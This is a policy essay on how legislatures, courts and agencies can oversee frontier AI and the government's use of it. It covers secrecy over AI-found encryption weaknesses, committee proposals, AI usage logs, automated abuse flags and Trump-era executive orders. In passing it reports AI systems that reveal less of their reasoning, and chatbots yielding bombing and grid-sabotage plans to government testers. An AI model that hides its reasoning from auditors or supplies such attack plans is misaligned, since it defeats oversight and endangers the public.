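Secrecy has slowed the spread of dangerous knowledge at least once. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld measurements showing that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurements and got them wrong. Because the correct results were secret, the mistake went uncorrected, and the Germans turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

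The wider evidence on secrecy is less encouraging. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and they disagree about secrecy. One finds that Szilard's campaign had at best limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argues that Soviet spies got past the security of even the Manhattan Project, so a developer with a secret lead should expect rivals close behind. According to another study, secrecy damages deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

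Secrecy's damage to deliberation is easy to miss because the arguments it prevents leave little trace. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by Szilard urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent it through official channels, where it stalled, and Truman did not see it before Hiroshima. A few months later, when the bomb was public knowledge and they could speak to people outside the chain of command, many of the same scientists campaigned against the May–Johnson bill and helped defeat it.

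When a government keeps an AI capability secret, it delays rivals and criminals, but it also excludes academics, journalists and most legislators, who might notice that the capability is dangerous or that officials are misusing it. If several developers are close to the same result, the delay may be short, but these outsiders cannot criticize the capability or its use for as long as it stays secret.

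### The double black box

Even people who are allowed to see the secrets may struggle to judge how an agency uses AI, because a system's own developers often cannot explain a particular result. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also classify what they do, so outsiders cannot see the system. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, calls this combination the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name.

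Traditional oversight depends on finding out why officials made their decisions. If an analyst recommends a strike on a suspected courier, an inspector with access to the file can read the memo, question the analyst and compare the reasons with the evidence. If a model ranked the man as a likely courier after combining thousands of phone records, the file may contain only a score. The officer who approved the strike can explain why he trusted the software but not why that man scored highly. The Senate could reconstruct the CIA's interrogation programme because officials had written down what they did and why. An equally determined inquiry into an automated programme might recover every input and output and still not explain why the model produced those results.

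Deeks wants Congress to treat the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat like covert action, with high-level approval and notice to legislators. Because she doubts that Congress and the courts will provide enough oversight on their own, she also looks to government lawyers, technology companies and foreign allies.

Her argument relies more on how the institutions work than on documented failures, which secrecy would tend to conceal. It may be too pessimistic in one respect, because an inspector could rerun a model's decision a thousand times with the suspect's nationality changed, which is impossible with a human analyst. The inspector would need technical staff, access to the exact version the agency used and, for a rented model, the company's help. Most oversight laws provide access only to documents, which would not be enough for this test.

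### The cryptography findings of 2026

The discovery of weaknesses in widely used encryption shows how these choices work in practice. Over several months, AI developers told different groups different things:

- On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two earlier findings openly. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved attacks on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither affected systems in use.
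- From the summer, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They informed the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models.
- The NSA asked the companies to pause this research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a news summary, describes a narrower request, that only small, defined teams continue and that they coordinate closely with the agency.
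- On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate theoretical attack on a newer kind of encryption. It had first shown the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, as Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*.
- On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers.
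- On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had made the discoveries separately. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

The public therefore learned of the problem months after the NSA did. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. An American official tried to reassure the public that nobody was draining bank accounts.

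It is unclear when Congress found out. VandeHei says the companies told the NSA and the testing centre, and does not mention legislators. The agencies promised in December to keep working with Congress, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. It is open to argument whether the agencies' duty to keep the intelligence committees informed covers a weakness that a company has reported to an agency.

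The case for keeping the methods secret is strong, because a description of the attack would help others repeat it. Whether to name the affected algorithms is a harder choice, since the names would guide attackers but also help a hospital or bank decide what to replace first. The companies also withheld their exact discovery timelines. These would give a rival some idea of how difficult the work was, but they would be at least as useful to anyone asking whether the companies and the government had waited too long.

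Independent experts could provide little of the missing information. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) found that academic cryptographers had largely stayed silent. As he understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms. The best technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

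Their distrust has a basis, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. Thieves obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 other hackers used it to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. This time the agency did urge people to replace vulnerable encryption, but for several months outsiders couldn't check whether it was preparing a warning or exploiting the discovery.

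VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but calls the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. That may be a fair judgment of the result, but the process lacks the safeguards that Mark and Scher say courts require of a licensing system, such as published standards and a right to go to court. It also depends on cooperation. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused, and according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the joint statement suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI are still running such tests.

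Companies also keep secrets from the public for their own reasons. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers know how much is missing only because METR was free to tell them. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but no official approved the redactions and nobody outside the company can appeal against them.

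### Notice, expiry dates and public summaries

The least risky remedy is to require an agency to tell legislators when a company reports a dangerous capability. Members of Congress need no security clearance, and the intelligence committees already have cleared staff and secure rooms. A useful requirement would set a deadline in days, include technical staff in the briefings (unlike those for the Gang of Eight), and cover any restriction the agency asked the company to accept. Legislators still could not stop the agency without passing a law, but they could ask why a warning was delayed.

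Expiry dates would help with secrets that nobody reviews. The 25-year limit in the classification order is far too long for AI, where a capability can go from a laboratory to free software in a year or two. A limit of a few months would be better, and the agency would have to give new reasons for any extension. Renewal alone seems to be a weak safeguard, because agencies must renew invention secrecy orders every year and the total still grows. Someone outside the agency would therefore need to approve extensions.

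Public summaries can reveal the scale of a secret activity without its details. Congress requires the intelligence agencies to report each year on their decisions to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter described the first such report to become public. The report showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret. A similar summary for AI could state how many models the government had asked companies to delay, for how long and on what general grounds. It would be of little use if the government left out the most revealing number, as it did with the software flaws.

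California already applies a version of this idea to companies through SB 53, its frontier AI law, which has been in force since January 2026. Large developers may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years. The rule covers only documents the law requires, so it probably wouldn't cover a voluntary outside assessment like METR's.

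### Protected channels for whistleblowers

These remedies depend on officials and companies reporting honestly, so insiders also need a safe way to report a failure. Since 1998, intelligence employees and contractors have been able to report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Later laws forbid retaliation, but a whistleblower who suffers it must generally rely on inspectors general and cannot sue. That protection looks weaker since the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025.

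A 2019 complaint showed how the channel can fail. An intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after government lawyers advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress obtained the complaint only because Atkinson told the committees it existed. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. Government lawyers could raise the same objection to a complaint about a secret arrangement with an AI company.

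Employees of AI companies have newer and narrower protection. In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company for criticising it. SB 53 now bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the gravest safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem may not qualify. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which leaves little help for an employee who thinks an agency is using a model in a legal but dangerous way.

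A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect a much wider group, including contractors, and let them sue. In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they do not override national laws on classified information.

Nobody has yet publicly used these channels in the encryption case. A researcher who believed the NSA was hiding a crime could go to an inspector general or an intelligence committee. But a researcher who only thought hospitals should have been told in July about the weaknesses would have no clear wrongdoing to report and no protected way to tell the hospitals.

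## How can a legislature oversee the government's AI today?

To oversee the government's AI, a legislative committee needs responsibility for the subject, staff who understand the technology and access to the systems that agencies use in secret. Congress has some of each, but no committee has all three.

Committees divide oversight by department. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, and the judiciary committees oversee the FBI. All of these agencies can rent the same company's model, but no committee oversees how the government as a whole uses it.

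Even senior legislators have had to write letters to get basic facts. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee and its senior Democrat, led five colleagues in asking six AI companies what rules governed the Defense Department's use of their models, according to his office's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (2026). In August he and four others asked the administration how it judged whether a new model threatened national security, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In September Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The law entitles the intelligence committees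 to be "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but an Army office's use of a chatbot for planning may not count as one.

### Congress's technical advisers

Congress used to have its own technical advisers. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to study new technologies for its committees, under a board of six senators and six representatives divided equally between the parties. The office also studied secret military programmes. In 1988 it published a study of President Reagan's planned missile defences, warning that the software might fail catastrophically when first used in battle.

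Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and the next year they stopped funding the office. Its budget was only about $22 million a year. Critics said that other bodies could do the same work and that its reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to affect votes. Slow reports would be a bigger problem with AI. Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again, as Forethought recommends. In December 2025 Noveck (2025), who directs a research centre on government and technology, told a House subcommittee that Congress needed new tools and better ways of drawing on outside expertise.

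Part of the office's work passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress and has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. GAO can test commercial AI well. In November 2026 it reported that its investigators had posed as attackers and obtained usable plans from four leading chatbots for a bombing and for sabotaging the electricity grid. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that each plan took less than 12 hours. The investigators did not need an agency's cooperation because anyone can use those chatbots, but they would need it to test a classified system.

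The GAO can sue most agencies that refuse to hand over records. It cannot sue over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and it cannot audit the CIA's confidential spending. In 1988 the Justice Department advised that only the intelligence committees could review intelligence activities, a view the GAO rejects. Under a directive that Congress ordered in 2010, intelligence agencies generally cooperate with the GAO but may withhold information about collection operations, analysis and methods.

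In practice, the GAO could probably learn what an intelligence agency paid for a model and whether the agency trained its staff to use it. It probably could not learn what analysts asked the model or whom the model identified as suspects. The GAO has much better access to the rest of the Defense Department, although the department left classified projects out of its first AI inventory, which the GAO reviewed in 2022.

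Legislators also have to ask for audits. In 2008 the GAO's head, David Walker, told senators that his staff had office space at the NSA but did not use it, because Congress was not requesting any work there. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would have the GAO examine how well federal agencies are adopting AI, according to the news site FedScoop. Forethought wants Congress to expand the GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security, which is closer to what legislators need for oversight. But more auditors would achieve little in the intelligence agencies unless Congress also changed the rules on access.

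### The committee proposals of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were racing to build systems that could improve themselves. Several proposals for a new congressional body followed.

The next day Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the leaders of both parties for a Senate select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular purpose. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* lists topics from national security to children's safety and energy. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 24 September. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports that he wanted the committee to coordinate existing committees, not displace them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, adds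 that the committee would bring in technical experts.

Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, revived the idea of a select committee on AI on 19 November in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen said he supported it but spoke of a joint committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press story published the next day. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also argues for a committee of both chambers. The think tank is most concerned about AI that carries out AI research, which it considers an urgent threat that requires decisive action.

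According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster discussed a select committee with the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, before the election. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) instead proposes a temporary commission with six months to produce its first report. She cites the 9/11 Commission and an earlier commission that reconsidered the intelligence agencies after the Cold War.

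| Proposal | Members | Role in legislation | Subpoenas | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Senators, with both parties sharing the leadership | Recommends | Yes | Not specified |
| Luján | Senators from both parties | Recommends | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hickenlooper | Senators | Not specified | Not specified, beyond "power and resources" | Not specified |
| House Democrats | Representatives | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
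| Center for American Progress | Senators and representatives | Depends on the measure creating it | Depends on that measure | Depends on that measure |
| Baird | Legislators, former officials, AI developers, other companies, public interest groups and independent experts | Recommends | Not specified | Not specified |

Congress can make a joint select committee powerful. In 2011 it created one on the budget deficit, with 12 members split equally between the parties, and guaranteed that any bill the committee proposed would get a vote in both chambers. The members could not agree on a bill.

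For oversight of the government, the last column matters most. Agencies share intelligence mainly with the intelligence committees and could refuse to brief a new AI committee. One solution would be to reserve some of its seats for members of the intelligence and armed services committees. The Senate already fills part of its intelligence committee from other committees this way.

Most of the proposals also say little about the government's own use of AI. Hickenlooper wants outside evaluation of models, rules to hold companies accountable and perhaps a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. Baird asks what the government should do about developers and how agencies should share information with them. Gallego comes closest to covering it, because his list includes civil rights, elections and national security. A committee set up to supervise companies could ask what the Pentagon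 does with their models, but only if its founding resolution made that part of its job.

### Turf and capture

Existing committees have reasons to resist losing jurisdiction over AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders, the likely chair of the health and labour committee, did not endorse the plan. In the House, some incoming chairs were trying to protect their jurisdictions by lobbying against a select panel, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

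Cruz's objection does not really apply to Luján's or Hickenlooper's plan, because both senators want a committee that complements the others. But a committee that takes no authority from existing ones may have little influence. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was strong largely because every atomic bill had to go through it, whereas a coordinating committee could hold hearings but other committees could ignore its advice. Congress has already tried weaker arrangements, and Hindustan Times notes that earlier working groups and committees on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

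The other worry is capture, in which the industry gains too much influence over its overseers. Baird would give AI developers seats on the commission because they know the technology best, but they would then help write rules for their own products and for their government customers. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) gives an example from 2023, when Schumer held nine "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives met senators without the press or public present. The resulting report stressed funding for AI and said little about safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy also helped kill later bills, because few people understood why they mattered. That is hard to show, since Schumer blames the bills' failure on Republicans leaving the negotiations.

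After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep allies of the big technology companies from chairing the relevant committees, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. Republicans are instead suspicious of groups that warn about AI. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits of this kind that have some ties to Anthropic's staff. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. A committee with members and witnesses from only one side of this dispute would have trouble persuading the other side.

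### After the midterm elections

None of the proposed bodies exists yet. The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Schumer beat Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee, in the leadership vote on 1 December, and has not said whether he supports one. In October, Jeffries, the likely speaker, declined to rule out a select panel.

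President Trump could not veto a select committee, because the Senate can create one by its own resolution and a joint committee needs only the agreement of both chambers. Republican senators could still filibuster, and the Democrats would need four of them to reach the 60 votes that end a debate. Gallego's promise of shared leadership might help to win them over, but Hickenlooper's letter might not, because he also recommends the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". A House committee needs only a simple majority, so the main obstacle for Jeffries is the Democrats who would become committee chairs.

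A commission like Baird's would normally require a law, which the president could veto. The closest bill before Congress, which is bipartisan, would set up an Economy of the Future Commission on jobs, education and competitiveness, with an interim report due within seven months, according to MeriTalk (2026). The commission would also cover the federal government's adoption of AI, but mainly as an economic question.

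Members of both parties in the House have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system fails, drawing on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so it will learn only what those contacts choose to tell it.

### Reporting duties in the defence bills

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy, offers a more reliable route because Congress passes one every year. The 2026 Act, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Defense Department to form a team to assess the AI models it uses and develop a standard method for doing so. It also created a steering committee of senior officials to consider far more capable future systems, including how the department should adopt them and keep humans in control. That committee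 must report to Congress's defence committees by 31 January 2027. Another provision requires the department to give notice when it waives its own policy on autonomous weapons.

Legislators should learn from these required reports how the department plans to manage AI. The reports do not have to cover how officials have used a particular model, so misuse could go unreported even if every report arrived on time.

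Reports often arrive late, and one of the few ways Congress can punish this is to withhold officials' travel money. The 2026 Act withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until the department supplied overdue reports and unedited video of its strikes on boats. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's 2027 bill would withhold officials' travel funds until the secretary reported on changes to how the department buys software. The penalty is small compared with the department's budget, but it falls on the people responsible for the delay.

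Field, who compared the House and Senate versions in July, sees them as attempts to check the Pentagon after disputes over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. But the bills would abolish about 40 reporting requirements. That may help oversight if nobody reads the reports, since the officials who write them could instead report on something Congress wants to know.

The 2027 bill was still unfinished on 1 December. Lawmakers were trying to add limits on AI chip sales to China, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. Until negotiators settle on one text, they could still drop any reporting duty that appears in only one version.

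### What the minority can obtain

In October 2026 two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, tried to find out how President Trump himself used AI. They were the senior minority members of the Judiciary and Oversight committees. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they cited press reports that Trump had spent hours using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. Trump reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Maduro, a month before the American raid.

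Raskin and Garcia also raised two military cases as examples of AI misuse. One was an American strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children. In the other, the military misidentified a ship and prepared to intercept it, which they said could have started a war with China. They asked for a private briefing by 11 November on several subjects:

- how the White House keeps records of what people type into chatbots and what comes back
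- its contracts with AI suppliers
- its safeguards against hacking and improper access to data
- its methods for detecting breaches of the rules
- past incidents that had raised concern

The White House had no legal duty to give them the briefing. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) distinguishes between voluntary requests, which any member can make, and compulsory demands. Members of the minority can invite some witnesses to hearings and propose subpoenas for people or documents, but the majority can vote the subpoenas down. The minority also cannot schedule hearings, so in August 2026 a group of House Democrats had to ask the Republican speaker to call in the heads of the AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

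A 1928 statute lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from an executive agency. Courts have never settled whether the members can enforce it, and it probably does not apply to the president's own staff.

Raskin and Garcia also argued that the chats were official records under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official papers public property. If they are right, the White House must keep the chats. But the Act mainly governs what happens to records after a president leaves office, and it gives a minority member no right to read them before then. The White House may also lack a full copy, since the only one could be on xAI's computers if the president used Musk's own account.

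Such a letter can still put allegations on the record, prepare for a later investigation and warn officials to preserve evidence. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the two men's party gains the power to subpoena when the new Congress meets on 3 January. A committee could then demand xAI's records as well as the government's, and a company cannot claim a president's privileges for itself.

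But the White House can resist a subpoena for a long time. House Democrats subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Several generations of AI models come out in two years, so a committee investigating a chatbot's advice would need to quickly secure the exact version that gave it.

### Complete logs of government AI use

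Forethought proposes automating some of the oversight. Its plan starts with complete logs of how officials use AI, which the law would treat as federal records. The National Archives currently tells agencies to keep AI material they rely on for decisions or official business, but each agency decides when that applies. An official who asks a chatbot for ideas and then acts on one could decide that the conversation was only a personal convenience that need not be kept.

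A useful log would record who gave an instruction, what the system did, which data it used and which version of the model was running. The agency itself would have to store the log, because many contracts forbid the developer from keeping data. Someone outside the chain of command should hold a second copy, so that a minister or general could not delete the record of an embarrassing order alone.

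Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, which makes them easier to audit in this respect than human officials, whose thoughts leave no such record. Investigators should not rely too heavily on this reasoning, however. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that advocates of regulation warn that newer systems do more work on their own and reveal less of their reasoning. A log of the systems' actions would remain useful even if their written reasoning became unreliable.

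Officials could also evade the system by using a private phone, as some officials have done with personal email. A log of every question that spies and soldiers ask the AI would be one of the most valuable targets for a foreign intelligence service. Keeping each agency's log separate would limit the damage from a theft, but would make it harder for an overseer to trace an operation that involved several agencies.

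### Automatic flags

No committee could read such logs, so Forethought suggests that software search them and send suspicious cases to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. But serious abuse is probably rare, so most of the flagged cases could be false alarms. Suppose an agency's staff make a million requests a day, ten of which are abusive. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 legitimate requests, it will produce about 109 flags a day, of which nine are real. A team of trained investigators might be able to review that many, but a few senators with other duties could not. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 legitimate requests, there would be about 1,000 false alarms a day.

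Someone must also define what counts as suspicious. If the agency writes the definition, it can leave out whatever its leaders want to hide. If the definition becomes public, officials can word their requests to avoid it.

The surveillance court has dealt with automated systems that broke its rules. It had allowed the NSA to search its database of Americans' phone records only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that an automatic alert list had been checking new records against 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The NSA later found that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Judge Reggie Walton responded by requiring the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies.

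The case suggests that a court can act firmly when it learns of a violation, but this court depended on the government to report it, and by then the violation had continued for more than two years. An automatic flag might have revealed it on the first day if someone had programmed the court's rule into the software correctly.

A court would also need legal authority to act on a flag, because federal judges normally wait for a party to bring a case. Congress could pass a law requiring the government to explain each serious flag to the judges. A committee could ask questions without such a law, but it could not stop the operation, because the Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in 1983. The executive would probably object to sending legislators live reports on military operations. Delaying most flags by a few days would partly meet that objection, but legislators would then learn about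 some abuses only after the harm was done.

### AI tools for legislators

Forethought's third idea is to give legislators and judges better AI of their own, along with training and technical experts on temporary fellowships. A committee that receives a million pages of logs could use a model to find where they contradict an official's testimony. Such a model would have saved a lot of time for the staff who reconstructed the CIA's interrogation programme from six million pages.

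For secret work, the committee would need a model on its own classified network and staff to check the model's findings against the documents. It would probably have to buy the model from one of the companies that supply the executive. A committee investigating how the Pentagon used one company's model would be safer running the evidence through a competitor's model as well.

A tool in Jeffries's office shows another risk. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes Caucus Pulse, a program that a staff member built largely with Anthropic's Claude. It went through 114,647 social media posts in about six weeks, tracked factions among House Democrats and drafted attacks on Republicans. After Coxon's resignation, it recommended that Jeffries pursue hearings "rather than a bill" and avoid repeating the researcher's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said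 he had not known about the program and had never used its material.

The advice about the donations may have been politically sensible, but it had nothing to do with whether Coxon was right. Legislators could end up with excellent tools for managing their party but poor ones for examining the executive, because elections give them a stronger reason to pay for party tools. Congress could fund a service for committee investigations that is open to both parties, and bar its use for campaign and messaging work.

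## Can the body that oversees frontier AI be independent of the president?

While Congress debates which committee should handle AI, President Trump has set up his own arrangements for examining frontier models through an executive order, a one-page agreement with six companies and a task force. Every official who runs them answers to him. Congress could create a stronger regulator by statute, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss, for any reason, the heads of an agency that enforces the law against private parties. A regulator able to block a model would have to enforce the law in this way, so the president could dismiss its heads too.

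### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives the central decision to the NSA rather than to the Center.

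The order gave officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

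The other was a voluntary framework for companies. A developer can ask whether a model in training is likely to qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and choose those partners together with officials. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

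Suppose a company is training a model called Heron and plans to give it to selected partners on 1 October.

| Stage | What happens | Who outside the executive knows | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | In August the company asks whether Heron is likely to qualify | The company | The company, by not asking |
| Testing | The NSA runs its secret benchmark | The company, which may not see the result | Nobody, once the company has handed Heron over |
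| Designation | The NSA's director declares Heron a covered frontier model | The company, if officials tell it | Nobody, under the order |
| Early access | Officials use Heron from 1 September | The company | The company, by refusing or by negotiating terms |
| Trusted partners | The company and officials agree on who gets Heron first | The company and the chosen partners | The company |
| Release | The company sells Heron to the public | Everyone | Anyone, but too late to affect the earlier stages |

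The order does not mention Congress, and the NSA could argue that its duty to inform the intelligence committees does not cover tests of an American company's product. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A company could still rely on other laws, but a hospital that officials left off the partner list would have little basis for a legal challenge and might not know the list existed.

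Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that companies cannot refuse the label, see the benchmark or contest the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026). He is right about the order's text, but in practice the NSA needs a company's help to test an unreleased model, and the order attaches no penalty to the label. The larger gap is in what the order covers. It deals with hacking ability and sets no limits on what agencies may do with a model during their early access, except that they must protect the company's secrets and property.

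Under its own terms, the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence, but the executive had other ways to block a model. Later in June, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and it asked OpenAI to limit a new model family to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Legislators from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The president could therefore already stop a release, at least for a few weeks, without a regulator, published criteria or a vote.

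By late July, the White House had shown companies a draft of the standards the order called for but had not published it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

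The accord describes four layers of control within each company. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes them at length:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
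- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord's key sentence, on what companies "should" do, is too vague for anyone to prove a breach. The companies say elsewhere in the document that they are committed to the controls. All four layers report within the company, so neither Congress nor the public would learn what an auditor found.

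Londono (2026) suggests in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that broke its public promises. That would make the accord partly enforceable against companies, but not against the government, which promised nothing in it about its own use of AI.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order gives nobody new power over AI, but investigators searching federal records will now need to look for both terms.

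Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

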